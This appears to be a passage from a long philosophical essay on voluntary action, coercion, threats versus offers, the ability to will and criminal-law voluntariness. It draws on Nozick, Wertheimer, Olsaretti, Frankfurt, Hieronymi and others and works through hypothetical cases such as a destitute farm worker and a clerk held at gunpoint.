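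Daisy and Wendy might spend their days in the same way, but for different reasons. Daisy would take a road across the desert if somebody built one, while Wendy would carry on as before even if somebody pulled down the fence. Bornschein (2022) draws on this part of Olsaretti's account in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, noting that a person with no acceptable alternative still acts voluntarily if she would have done the same thing with better options.

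### How to tell a threat from an offer

When the pressure comes from another person rather than from a desert or a storm, we can also ask whether that person has coerced the agent. Much of the modern debate starts from the answer that the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave in 1969. His conditions fit the clerk's case well. The robber wants to stop the clerk from keeping the till shut. He says that he will shoot if it stays shut, which would make keeping it shut worse for the clerk than opening it. The clerk believes him and opens the till, partly to make it less likely that the robber will shoot.

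On this account, coercion has to succeed. If the clerk refuses, the robber has only tried to coerce him. Kiener adds the case of a victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money because he feels sorry for the robber. The robber has not coerced him either, because the threat is not why he complied.

Threats are hard to distinguish from ordinary offers because the two have much the same structure. A travel agent who will provide a holiday only if the customer pays also attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. Nozick therefore compares each proposal with a baseline, which is how things would go for the recipient without the proposal.

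To apply the test, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. For the robber's victim, the less welcome outcome is keeping her valuables and getting hurt. Normally she would keep them without getting hurt, so the robber has made a threat. For the travel agent's customer, it is paying nothing and getting no holiday. Most people are in that position on most days, so the travel agent has made an offer.

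Nozick describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and he recognised that this can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Suppose a slave-owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day proposes to omit the next beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. The proposal improves on what usually happens, which would make it an offer, but it is a threat when compared with what ought to happen. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

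In another of his cases, by contrast, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. We may suppose that the dealer is morally required to sell no drugs, but the addict would prefer the usual sale. The usual sale is therefore the baseline, and the dealer has made a threat.

Even so, what usually happens can be a poor guide to whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Zimmerman cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a shopkeeper who raises a price makes the customer worse off than usual, but has normally just made a less attractive offer. Letting people's preferences settle every case, as Michael Gorr has proposed, works no better. Most people would prefer free electricity, so on this view a company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be making a coercive threat.

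Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) gives morality a larger role and sets two conditions for coercion. First, the speaker must propose to leave the other person worse off than that person ought to be, typically by violating his rights. Second, the proposal must leave that person no reasonable choice but to give in. An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" meets the first condition, but one who says "Do your job or I will fire you" does not. The second condition excludes trivial threats and also depends on what the speaker demands. In Kiener's examples, a threat to trample somebody's flowers does not entitle the person threatened to kill, but a threat to cut off his arm may entitle him to damage a car.

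This explains, without relying on the slave's preferences, why the slave-owner's proposal is coercive. It works less well for lawful threats. A police officer who says "Drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting within her rights, but the gunman's alternative is as bad as the clerk's. Wertheimer's first condition helps us decide whether she has wronged the gunman, but not how much choice he had.

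Zimmerman's deeper objection is that if we have to know who violated whose rights before we can say that anyone was coerced, calling an arrangement coercive adds nothing to the case against it. But people on both sides of political arguments treat coercion as wrong because it takes away freedom.

Zimmerman is also wary of letting the wickedness of the demand decide whether there was coercion. Someone who lies under a threat can more easily plead that he had to than someone who kills under the same threat. One explanation is that the killer was never coerced. Zimmerman thinks we can just as easily say that both were coerced, but that the killer was obliged to resist. His explanation fits Alcmaeon's case better, because the curse would have been just as frightening if Alcmaeon's father had demanded only a lie. We can then agree with Aristotle that Alcmaeon should have refused, without denying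 that his father put him under terrible pressure.

### When there is no acceptable alternative

Olsaretti holds that a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, whether or not anyone has made a threat. This definition covers the captain as well as the clerk, and it explains why Daisy's choice to stay differs from Wendy's.

The standard for whether an alternative is acceptable must be objective, or people could make their choices non-voluntary just by being fussy. Colburn gives the example of a guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. If the guest's opinion determined which drinks were acceptable, he would drink champagne non-voluntarily at every party. Olsaretti suggests well-being as the standard, and an alternative that requires somebody to go without food, water or shelter would fail it.

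But a person can be wrong about what her alternatives are. A robber threatens Hilda, a bank manager, with an empty gun. She believes it is loaded and opens the safe to save her life. The robber then threatens another manager, Grace. The gun is now loaded, but Grace has heard Hilda's story and assumes it is still empty. She opens the safe because she dislikes her employers.

Hilda did not know that she had an acceptable alternative, whereas Grace wrongly believed that she had one. Colburn argues that Hilda acted non-voluntarily and Grace voluntarily, because voluntariness depends on why each of them opened the safe, and therefore on what she believed. Facts about well-being still determine whether an option, as the person understands it, is acceptable. Olsaretti accepted Colburn's point in her reply, and Bornschein quotes a later wording of hers that refers to the alternatives "which the chooser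 believes she faces".

She asked why some beliefs should count and others should not. Hilda's mistake about the gun makes her choice non-voluntary, but the guest's mistake about drinks does not affect whether his is voluntary. Aristotle's treatment of ignorance suggests an answer. He pardons people who are ignorant of the particular circumstances, such as a man who takes his son for an enemy, but not people who are ignorant of how one ought to choose. Hilda's mistake is of the first kind because it concerns a particular gun, and the guest's is of the second kind because it concerns what matters.

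Colburn does not blame Hilda for her mistake, but he also considers people who could have found out earlier that they had an acceptable alternative. He says we might blame such a person for not finding out, but she still acts non-voluntarily if she sincerely believes, when she chooses, that she has no acceptable alternative.

Colburn and Olsaretti still disagree about options that are unacceptable only because they are morally wrong. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond may jump in because walking on would be unthinkable. If "unacceptable" includes "morally unacceptable", he rescues the baby non-voluntarily, and Colburn thinks we could no longer praise him for it. Colburn therefore counts only options that would do serious harm to the agent, or to people whose well-being the agent treats as his own. Harm to the tyrant's hostages would count, as would the bullet Hilda feared,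 but a guilty conscience would not. Olsaretti finds this part of his argument less convincing and thinks the moral character of the options can matter.

### A dangerous job for a destitute worker

Colburn describes a man called Carlos who will starve unless he takes a farm job that regularly exposes him to dangerous pesticides. Suppose the farmer did nothing to make Carlos poor and tells him the truth about the chemicals. Carlos takes the job because he would otherwise starve.

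Nobody has used force on Carlos, so Aristotle would call his choice at most mixed, and closer to voluntary than involuntary. Hobbes would say Carlos is free to refuse even though he fears hunger. By Nozick's baseline test, the farmer has made an offer rather than a threat, since Carlos would be starving even if the farmer had said nothing.

Nozick reaches a similar verdict for a different reason in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He says a worker who must work or starve still chooses voluntarily to work, as long as the people whose choices left him in that position acted voluntarily and within their rights. This makes it hard to judge whether Carlos acts voluntarily unless we investigate what strangers did. If a swindler took his savings years ago, the answer might change, even though his hunger, the job and his reasons for taking it would be the same.

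Wertheimer's test also depends on rights, but the relevant rights are Carlos's claims against the farmer. If the farmer owes Carlos nothing, refusing to employ him leaves him no worse off than he ought to be, so the farmer does not coerce him, even though Carlos has no reasonable choice. If every worker has a right to protection from poison, the answer is less clear, because the farmer could respect that right by not hiring anyone.

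Zimmerman thinks that an offer can sometimes coerce. In his example, two people own factories on an island. One kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. The other had no part in the kidnapping, but finds the man before the kidnapper returns and offers him an equally bad job. Both exploit him. Zimmerman argues that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper prevents him from seeking better work on the mainland. For an offer to be coercive, the better situation must also have been feasible. Carlos's farmer resembles the second owner, unless he has been keeping Carlos away from other employers.

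The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even in the first owner's case, the coercion may lie in the kidnapping, with the offer merely taking advantage of it. Joan McGregor puts less weight on how the weaker party came to be dependent. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it and it takes advantage of its power to influence whether some serious evil befalls him. By that standard, the second factory owner coerces too, and Carlos's farmer probably does.

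| Test | Verdict on Carlos | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Mixed, but closer to voluntary | Physical force |
| Hobbes | Free, despite his fear | An external obstacle, such as chains |
| Nozick's baseline | Not coerced | A better normal or moral baseline |
| Wertheimer | Not coerced | A threat to violate his rights |
| Zimmerman | Exploited at most | The farmer keeps him from better work |
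| McGregor | Probably coerced | The farmer does not use his power over him |
| Olsaretti | Non-voluntary | He would take the job even with good alternatives |

Part of this disagreement disappears if we ask separately whether Carlos is constrained and what the farmer has done to him. The two factory owners offer the man on the beach the same job and the same escape from hunger. Zimmerman grants that a man washed ashore by a storm would be just as unfree to look for better work, and denies only that anyone would have coerced him. So Carlos can be constrained even though the farmer has not coerced him. Olsaretti's test is the best of these for the first question, because it depends on his alternatives and his reasons for acting. Wertheimer's and Zimmerman's tests are more useful for the second.

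Carlos's contract is not necessarily worthless either. Bornschein argues that if courts refused to enforce any agreement that somebody made because they had no acceptable alternative, very poor people could make few binding agreements, even with one another, and would find it harder to borrow money or start a business. He aims this argument at libertarians who might adopt Olsaretti's definition, but it gives anyone a good reason to treat constraint and the validity of contracts as separate questions.

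Bornschein recounts an exchange between Olsaretti and Gordon Barnes, who imagined a traveller lost in the desert and a guide who offers to lead him out. The traveller has no alternative, but the guide does him no injustice. Olsaretti replies that the case would be different if the guide demanded ten years' work at subsistence wages. She suggests that a forced exchange may be unjust only if one party intentionally and avoidably contributes to forcing the other's choice. The farmer's position would then depend partly on whether he could have offered safer work. Bornschein doubts that even the greedy guide contributes to forcing the traveller's choice, since the guide didn't cause him to get lost.

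Now suppose Carlos receives a second offer, to grow coca leaves for the drug trade in healthy conditions. He refuses because he thinks it wrong, and takes the pesticide job instead. Colburn concludes that Carlos now takes the pesticide job voluntarily, because the coca farm would not have harmed him. Colburn accepts this odd result because he thinks that Carlos deserves praise for his choice, and that people cannot deserve praise for what they do non-voluntarily. He adds that there may be other reasons to improve Carlos's working conditions.

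But we can praise Carlos for refusing to grow coca without saying that he was unconstrained in taking the farm job. These are different descriptions of what he did, and the praise applies to the first. It would be strange if a drug gang could make his work among the pesticides voluntary just by offering him a job that he was right to turn down. Olsaretti seems to have the stronger argument here.

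### Can a reward constrain?

Suppose Carlos already has a safe job and enough to live on, and the farmer offers him twenty times his wages to work for one season among the pesticides. Carlos might find the offer almost impossible to refuse, but Colburn would still say that he accepts it voluntarily. An option has to be unacceptable on its own merits, and a far more profitable offer does not make Carlos's present job unacceptable, even if keeping that job would now be irrational.

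Aristotle also denied that pleasant things compel us. If they did, he argued, every act would be compulsory, because everyone acts for the sake of something pleasant or noble. People who act under compulsion find it painful, whereas those who pursue a pleasure enjoy it. He also thought it absurd to take credit for our noble acts while blaming our disgraceful ones on pleasant things.

The remark about pain is the weakest of these, since a man can feel sick about taking a bribe and still take it. But the argument about credit is strong, and Zimmerman's account of the highwayman adds to it. The highwayman's victim wishes he had never had to choose. Carlos, who has a safe job, is probably delighted that the farmer came to him, and if he isn't interested he can go on as before.

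Some philosophers instead judge coercion by how much pressure a proposal puts on the will, which makes it harder for them to exclude rewards. Frankfurt's account requires a desire too powerful to resist, so it would count an irresistible offer as coercive. Joel Feinberg measures pressure by how unwelcome a person finds the alternatives, so an extremely tempting offer could coerce if refusing it felt bad enough. By the same standard, a threat to pat someone on the back could coerce him if he had a dire fear of it. This suggests that felt pressure is not enough to show that a person lacked an acceptable alternative, though it may indicate how hard he found it to choose.

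Feinberg's best-known example is more persuasive. A millionaire offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child, but only if she will have sex with him. Feinberg calls the offer coercive, although the millionaire did not cause the illness or her poverty. Under Zimmerman's test, it would be exploitation rather than coercion, however vile. On either view, the child's illness and the cost of the treatment severely constrain her. If the child were well, she would be free to refuse the same sum.

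The same is true of less shocking offers. Kiener mentions payments for taking part in clinical trials, made to people who have no other way to meet their basic needs. A starving person can be just as unable to refuse a small payment as a large one, though the large one may look more suspicious. The choice is non-voluntary because of what will happen if the person refuses. A reward by itself does not make that any worse, so it does not constrain. If a reward excites someone so much that he can no longer weigh reasons at all, the problem is with his ability to will, not with his alternatives.

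A proposal can also combine a reward with a threat, which philosophers call a "throffer". Suppose a thief offers a clerk £10,000 to open the safe and threatens to break her arm if she refuses. Under the baseline test this counts as a threat, because refusing will leave her worse off than if the thief had never approached her. But how free her choice is also depends on why she opens the safe. If she would have refused the money and acts only to save her arm, the bribe doesn't make her choice any freer. If she wants the money and doesn't believe the threat, she is in much the same position as an ordinary accomplice.

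The case is harder if either the money or the threat alone would have been enough to move her. By Nozick's conditions, the thief coerces her, since avoiding the broken arm need only be part of her reason. Colburn says that people who have a moral duty to do something that would also save them from serious harm act non-voluntarily only if avoiding the harm is their sole reason. If we apply this to the clerk, she opens the safe voluntarily. That seems the fairer description, because she would have done it for the money anyway. Colburn admits that it may be very hard in practice to know what moved a person. The clerk, for example, has good reason to tell the bank about the threat but not the £10,000.

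## What is the ability to will, and who has it?

A robber who threatens a bank clerk limits the clerk's choices but usually leaves the clerk's ability to will intact. A sleepwalker or a two-year-old either lacks this ability or isn't using it, even when nobody is threatening them. Philosophers disagree about what this ability consists of, and some doubt that it is a separate capacity.

### Aquinas on the will

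In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that an act is voluntary if its source is inside the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the act's end, or purpose. A stone thrown upwards does not move voluntarily, because the source of its movement is outside it. A falling stone does not move voluntarily either. According to the physics of Aquinas's day, the source of that movement is inside the stone, but the stone has no knowledge of the end.

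Aquinas holds that animals act voluntarily only in an imperfect way. Unlike a stone, a lion that sees a stag knows what it is after. But it doesn't think of the stag as a goal or consider how chasing it would serve that goal, so it moves towards the stag at once. A human being can deliberate about the end and the means, and may then pursue the end or leave it alone. In Aquinas's account, the will is "rational appetite", an inclination that depends on reason, which animals lack. Praise and blame belong only to fully voluntary acts.

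The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this freedom is mainly a freedom to choose means. Aquinas thinks our nature makes us want certain general ends, but no way of reaching them seems wholly good or the only one possible, so we can choose among the ways. We are also free not to think about something, as when an accomplice keeps her mind off the people whose savings she is stealing.

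Aquinas distinguishes the will's own act, which is wishing for something, from acts that the will commands, such as walking and speaking. Thieves who tie a clerk to a chair can stop him from walking to the alarm, but Aquinas thinks they can't force him to *will* to stay, because an inclination forced on him from outside would not be an act of his will. This makes it true by definition that the will can't be forced. If a drug made the clerk want to stay, the definition wouldn't help us decide whether to blame him for staying.

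### Aristotle's children and animals

Aquinas was building on Aristotle, who says that children and animals share in voluntary action. In *Aristotle on Animals, Agency, and Voluntariness*, Schauber explains that this creates a problem, because Aristotle also seems to hold that we are morally responsible for everything we do voluntarily. Children and animals would then be morally responsible for their voluntary actions, but Aristotle doesn't seem to believe that they are.

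Scholars disagree about whom Aristotle can hold responsible. Terence Irwin argues that Aristotle could, on his own terms, restrict responsibility to normal adults. Richard Sorabji sees no reason why Aristotle shouldn't hold a dog responsible for biting. Jean Roberts thinks that Aristotle has a different idea of responsibility from ours, and that he counts as responsible anyone whose behaviour can be changed by praise and blame.

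Schauber believes that all three misread Aristotle's purpose. In her view, his discussion of the voluntary explains when it is proper to express praise and blame, and we can properly praise or blame someone who isn't morally responsible. She gives three examples. Barbara says "Good Alice!" when her puppy sits on command. Susie's parents tell her she has done a great thing when she shares her toys. George gives up an evening at the cinema to drive a child to her school play after a minor car accident, and his friends say how kind he was.

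Barbara, like Susie's parents, uses praise to shape behaviour. This makes sense only if the behaviour isn't involuntary, since, as Aristotle says, nobody can persuade us not to feel hot or hungry. George's friends praise him because he deserves it for thinking about what the child wanted and doing more than duty required. So praise requires voluntary action in all three cases, but for different reasons, and only George has to be morally responsible.

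Schauber points out that we voluntarily brush our teeth without earning praise or blame, and that people can be to blame for harm they didn't cause voluntarily. Aristotle mentions lawmakers who doubled the penalty for drunken offenders. A drunk may not know what he is doing, but getting drunk was up to him.

This reading removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why George is responsible and the puppy isn't. Schauber's answer is a particular kind of reason, the ability to judge that it would be *bad* to satisfy a desire. She allows that many animals can work out how to get what they want, and that some may give up a small pleasure for a larger one later, but she thinks they can't make this judgment. A trained dog may leave the meat on the table, but only because of its training.

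Anton (2016), in *Sculpting Character*, agrees that we often praise small children without thinking they deserve it. In her reading of Aristotle, praise and blame are justified only if the behaviour is voluntary and if they could, at least in principle, help the agent form or improve a good character. This explains why we correct children, but it explains desert less well. We would still think a swindler deserved criticism if he became so hardened that no criticism could change him. Anton can reply that he could still improve "in principle", but then blame is justified because he has reason, whatever effect it would have on him.

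### Acts of will and Ryle's regress

A simpler account explains voluntary action by a volition, an inner act of will that makes the body move. *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?* quotes the Victorian judge James Stephen, who defined a voluntary act as a motion, or group of motions, accompanied or preceded by volition and directed towards some object.

Gilbert Ryle called volitions a myth in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known objection, he asks whether volitions are themselves voluntary. Suppose a clerk's volition to open the till is voluntary. On the theory Ryle rejects, an earlier volition must have produced it, an even earlier one must have produced that, and so on forever. But if the volition isn't voluntary, it is hard to see how it could make opening the till voluntary.

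One reply is that the theory explains what makes actions voluntary, and volitions aren't actions of the kind it is meant to explain. Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility*, says that no plausible version treats the will as a little agent with acts of its own. Volitions may be events that underlie what a person does. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose book *Act and Crime* (1993) Audi discusses, takes them to be intentions to make the simplest bodily movements we know how to make. These intentions carry out our more general ones. Forming an intention need not be a further action, so the regress doesn't start.

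This deals with only half of Ryle's objection. We still need to know why a movement is mine if it comes from an event I didn't choose. Hieronymi answers this in *What is a Will?* by arguing that our decisions are up to us in the same way as our beliefs, jealousies and distrust. We didn't first decide to have them, but we are answerable for them because other people can ask us for our own reasons for them. This seems right, but it means that the connection with reasons matters more than the inner event.

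Volitions also require too little of the agent to explain responsibility. A toddler who grabs a banknote may have a volition just like the accomplice's. A volition could distinguish grabbing from twitching, but it doesn't explain why we blame only the accomplice.

### The power to refrain

Aquinas says that we are masters of acting and not acting, and of willing and not willing. Modern philosophers including Anthony Kenny, Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward have developed a similar idea, the "two-way power". On this account, the ability to will is a power both to act and to refrain. Sugar has only a one-way power to dissolve, because it must dissolve once someone drops it into hot tea. A person who can speak has a two-way power, because they can either speak or keep quiet in the same situation.

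The account works well for omissions. Aquinas says that if a ship sinks because nobody was steering, we attribute the sinking to the helmsman only if he could have steered and steering was his job. The account does not require an inner event in which he decided to let go of the helm.

Steward thinks many animals also have two-way powers, so having such a power can't be all we look for when we ask whom to blame. Requiring one may also exclude some people we admire. Hieronymi describes people who find that they can't betray a friend because betrayal goes against what they care about most. If a man in this position keeps his friend's secret, we don't think less of him for being unable to reveal it. A defender of two-way powers can say that he had the power to betray his friend but was certain not to use it. It is a separate question whether anybody has such a power if earlier causes fix everything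 they do.

### Caring which desire moves you

Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 paper distinguishes desires about what to do, such as a desire to take a drug, from desires about our own desires. A person may want his wish to stay clean to be the one that moves him to act, and Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a "second-order volition". He calls a creature that has none a "wanton". A wanton may be clever at getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children were wantons.

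Suppose that two addicts take the same drug. One hates his craving and wants not to act on it, while the other has no view about it. For Frankfurt, only the first is a person in the full sense, and he takes the drug against his own will. Volitions alone don't distinguish the two addicts, because both reach for the syringe in the same way.

But people seem able to deserve blame without taking sides among their desires. If our accomplice never asks herself whether she wants to be moved by greed, she has still robbed the bank's customers. Taking sides doesn't always make a person fully blameworthy either. *Freedom and Blameworthy Actions*, a chapter of *Justifying Blame*, describes a woman who lost her only child a few years ago. She has drunk a few glasses of wine when a neighbour asks her to look after a sick child. When the child's temperature rises slightly, she decides to drive to the hospital.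 Most of us would judge her more gently because her loss has probably affected how she sees the danger. On Frankfurt's account her loss makes no difference, because she considered what to do and wholeheartedly decided to drive.

### Responding to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base responsibility on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they look for this capacity in the process that produces an action rather than in the whole person. The process must enable the agent to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and understandable way. They set a much weaker requirement for reacting to reasons, which is that in at least one possible situation the same process would lead the agent to act on a good reason to do otherwise.

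Distinguishing between understanding reasons and acting on them is useful because either ability can fail without the other. A toddler holding a banknote may give it up in exchange for a biscuit, but he can't yet see that it matters whose money it is. An addict may understand exactly why he should stop but fail to do so.

Fischer and Ravizza set a low standard for reacting to reasons because they think a process that can react to one reason can react to any. This is doubtful. A clerk might be so frightened of enclosed spaces that he would enter the bank's vault only to escape a fire. He can react to one reason to go in, but it would be unfair to conclude that he could also go in when the manager asks him to fetch some coins.

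| Account | What the agent needs | A two-year-old | An addict who wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts of will | An inner event that causes the movement | Has it | Has it |
| Two-way power | The power to act and to refrain | Seems to have it | Disputed |
| Frankfurt | A preference about which desire wins | Lacks it | Has it, but the other desire wins |
| Reasons-responsiveness | To recognise reasons, including moral ones, and react to them | Recognises too few | Recognises them, but reacts to few |

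Reasons-responsiveness best explains why we exempt the two-year-old, and it allows for older children who understand some reasons but not others. Philosophers still disagree about what the ability to respond to reasons consists of. Some think it makes us free even if determinism is true, and many of them analyse it as a set of dispositions, much as glass is disposed to break. *A Dilemma for Reductive Compatibilism* objects that this analysis can't adequately explain what it is about the ability that makes us free.

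### Is the will a special capacity?

Hieronymi contrasts two pictures of the will. In the more popular one, the will is a capacity to step back from everything that might influence us, including our own inclinations, and then determine for ourselves what to do. It is like a separate module in the mind that initiates activity. In the other picture, the will is the person's ordinary cares, beliefs, desires, fears and commitments, which together produce the activity for which we hold people responsible.

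On the first picture, the module mustn't be a little person inside the head, or we would have to ask about that person's will too. It must also work independently of the agent's character. But if its decisions don't depend on anything an accomplice cares about, it's unclear why we should treat them as hers. Hieronymi thinks nobody can meet all these demands together.

Her preferred picture has its own difficulty in explaining why we are specially responsible for what ordinary states of mind produce, even though other people can influence and even manipulate those states. She again answers that others can ask us for our reasons, because these states of mind show what we consider important. She admits that this makes us answerable only in a limited way, and that showing we are responsible in any stronger sense requires further argument.

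Hieronymi points out in *When Is an Action Voluntary?* that this second picture identifies the will by the kind of activity it produces, so if we accept it, defining a voluntary act as one that comes from the will would be circular. We have to begin with the activity, and ask what the person meant to do and what we can reasonably expect of her.

Hieronymi also argues that sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm have nothing wrong with their capacity for action. All their options are bad, which she calls a problem "in life". This is a good reason to keep constraint separate from the ability to will. We can use her second picture to decide whose act something was, but not always whether to blame that person. She allows that a delusion may shape so much of someone's life that it becomes part of his will. What he does because of it is then his own act, but he typically isn't responsible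 for it.

The term "ability to will" can name ordinary abilities working together, as "fitness" names what the heart, lungs and muscles can do. It need not refer to a special organ of decision. The term still has some content because, before deciding whether to blame someone, we can find out whether he is able to understand reasons and act on them.

### Having the ability and being able to use it

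Philosophers often test these accounts on illnesses and disabilities. Ciurria (2025), in *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies*, observes that theories of responsibility tend to treat disability as a problem or a test case. Timpe (2018), in *Agency and Disability*, thinks studying agency and disability together can teach us about human agency in general. He notes that a disability may affect whether someone has a capacity or whether they can exercise it. A clerk who speaks French still has that capacity while he is asleep, but he can't exercise it until he wakes up.

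Reflexes are the easiest case. Blinking has a purpose, but the person doesn't guide it. Hieronymi warns against using consciousness as the test, because I may notice myself blinking but not notice how my fingers close around a doorknob, even though only closing my fingers is something I do.

A sleepwalker is harder to classify, because opening a drawer looks like more than a reflex. Someone who believes in volitions might have to say that the sleepwalker has them. Reasons-responsiveness explains better why we don't blame him. If he found a note in the drawer saying that his flatmate needed the rent tomorrow, it would stop him if he were awake but make no difference to what he did while sleepwalking. He has the ability to will, but he can't use it while he is asleep.

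Some people lose their initiative after a brain injury, a condition doctors call abulia. A patient may sit for hours without starting anything, then get up and eat when a nurse asks him to. His muscles work, and he may agree that he ought to eat. He seems to be missing the step between seeing a reason and acting on it.

This case is a problem for a traditional definition of ability, described in *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010), on which a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. The patient would get up if he chose to, so by this definition he is able to get up, even though choosing is what he finds so difficult. Some philosophers reply that he is able to get up but unable to *bring himself* to. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this reply either exposes the definition to obvious counterexamples or fails to solve the problem. Schlosser,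 in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, tries to defend the approach by giving separate accounts of the ability to do otherwise and the ability to choose to do otherwise.

We need that distinction to assign blame, whatever we think of the definition. If the patient smells gas and doesn't report it, he isn't in the same position as a neighbour who couldn't be bothered, even though his legs work. But he may still deserve some blame. Timpe (2018), in *Executive Function, Disability, and Agency*, argues that some disabilities reduce agency without removing it, mainly by affecting executive function, roughly the abilities we use to plan, start and control what we do.

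Addiction may weaken the same abilities. An addict who puts away his syringe when a policeman walks past can clearly respond to some reasons, so he isn't like someone having a convulsion, but he may still find it hard to give up the drug. He might manage to wait ten minutes but not a month. To judge how much of the ability he has, we would have to know which reasons he responds to, and for how long.

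Tourette's syndrome causes sudden movements and sounds called tics. According to *Freedom and Blameworthy Actions*, people with Tourette's can control their "uncontrollable" impulses, but only with extreme effort, and they suffer greatly when they do. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect them to stay quiet all the time, even though they aren't literally incapable of it.

None of the four accounts captures this well, because each asks whether the agent has some power or attitude and leaves out how hard it is to use. A man with Tourette's might manage to keep silent while he hides from a robber, but it doesn't follow that his colleagues can demand the same silence every day at the office. He is rather like a person under threat, who could refuse but would suffer too much for it, except that his hardship comes from his own condition. It makes more sense to say that he has an excuse for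 the noise than that he is exempt from blame in general, since his tics would be no defence if he stole from the till.

The same chapter refers to Duggan and Gert, who wrote in 1979 of a "disability to will" in people with compulsions and phobias. Such a disability need not affect everything a person does. The clerk who can't bring himself to enter the vault may still be able to decide whether to falsify the accounts.

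### The voluntary act in criminal law

Criminal courts need a definite rule about what counts as voluntary. Under section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for US states, a person is guilty of an offence only if their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, and conduct under hypnosis don't count as voluntary. Neither does any other movement that isn't a product of the person's conscious or habitual "effort or determination".

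Few statutes that define particular crimes mention this requirement, according to the legal text *Voluntary Act*, but modern courts usually treat it as implicit. It seldom decides a case, and the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary on its own version says that in most cases it will be clear that the defendant acted voluntarily.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that a court may convict someone on the basis of one voluntary act, even if an involuntary one follows it. Suppose a man knows he is liable to blackouts, drives anyway, and hits a pedestrian while unconscious. Although the collision was involuntary, a court may convict him because he chose to set out.

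Acting voluntarily in the criminal law's sense requires much less than the ability to will. In Australia, the Attorney-General's Department's *Voluntariness* says that a plea of involuntary conduct succeeds only if the person had no capacity for choice. A clerk who acts at gunpoint, a small child and a man who attacks someone because of a delusion can therefore all act voluntarily. The law deals with them through separate rules on duress, infancy and insanity. This legal sense of "voluntary" is close to what Aquinas called the imperfectly voluntary, which animals such as lions are also capable of.

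Moore defends the requirement by arguing that a voluntary act is a movement caused by a volition. He starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's question about what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. Moore thinks a volition is left over. He also argues that beliefs and desires can't produce action by themselves, because they always conflict to some extent, and something has to settle the conflict and put the result into effect.

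Audi agrees that volitions could trigger actions, but he doubts that they settle conflicts. He imagines a parent who wants a teenage child to be both independent and obedient. The parent realises that lending the child the car might serve both aims, since the family's other rules will then seem less of a burden. This thought settles the matter, and any volition to lend the car results from it.

Audi also objects that intentions are lasting states, like the brittleness of glass, and can exist for years without causing anything. A trigger has to be an event, so he suggests that Moore would do better to identify volitions with *trying*. But he thinks other events can also trigger actions, with no apparent need for a volition as well. For example, a woman waiting to drop a key down a stairwell lets go when she sees it hanging still above her friend's hands, and someone else jumps up at the thought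 that the coffee is burning.

Moore's critics add that we notice far fewer volitions than his theory requires. He replies that we had to will each small movement when learning a skill, and that the same mental states may still cause the movements although we no longer notice them. Audi compares this with draining a waterlogged garden, where you need a shovel to dig the trenches, but afterwards the water runs through them without it.

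His objection is serious for a legal theory because much of what people do is habitual. A driver who changes gear while thinking about her dinner is acting voluntarily under the Model Penal Code, which expressly includes habit. If courts had to find a separate volition behind each movement of her hand, they would be looking for something that neither she nor anyone else had observed. They can instead ask whether she was guiding the car, and whether she would have driven differently if a child had stepped into the road.

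## Does responsibility also require a will free from prior causes?

An accomplice who opens her employer's safe for money acts intentionally, under no threat and with a working ability to will. But her greed, her debts and her habit of ignoring other people's losses all have causes, some from before she was born. Some philosophers think that if these causes made it certain she would open the safe, we cannot fairly blame her.

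Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards, including every human act. Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, while incompatibilists believe that they can't. Some incompatibilists, known as libertarians, hold that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false. They have no special connection with political libertarians.

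Freedom from prior causes is different from freedom from constraint. If determinism is true, earlier causes fix what both the accomplice and the clerk at gunpoint do, but only the clerk is constrained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the "classical compatibilists" Thomas Hobbes and David Hume argued that the opposite of freedom is external constraint, and that attempts to describe a deeper freedom end in confusion.

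### An argument on LessWrong

People easily confuse the two kinds of freedom, as they did in a 2011 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. In *Separate morality from free will*, Goetz (2011) objects to Immanuel Kant's view that morality requires free will. He argues that morality is about doing the right thing, and that working out which values are right is hard enough without also solving the problem of free will. He adds that people who tie morality to free will may give up on morality when they stop believing in free will. He concludes that moral behaviour must be intentional but need not be free.

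One commenter replied that "free will" is an everyday idea with two parts. The act must be willed, meaning deliberate, and free, meaning uncoerced. Taking somebody else's purse by mistake isn't willed, and giving a mugger your wallet isn't free. We judge bad acts more harshly when they are both willed and free, and the commenter saw good practical reasons for this that have nothing to do with religion. Goetz answered that "willed" was what he had meant by "intentional", and that philosophers who debate free will aren't asking whether an act was coerced. The commenter pointed out that Goetz had twice said what free will isn't and still hadn't defined it.

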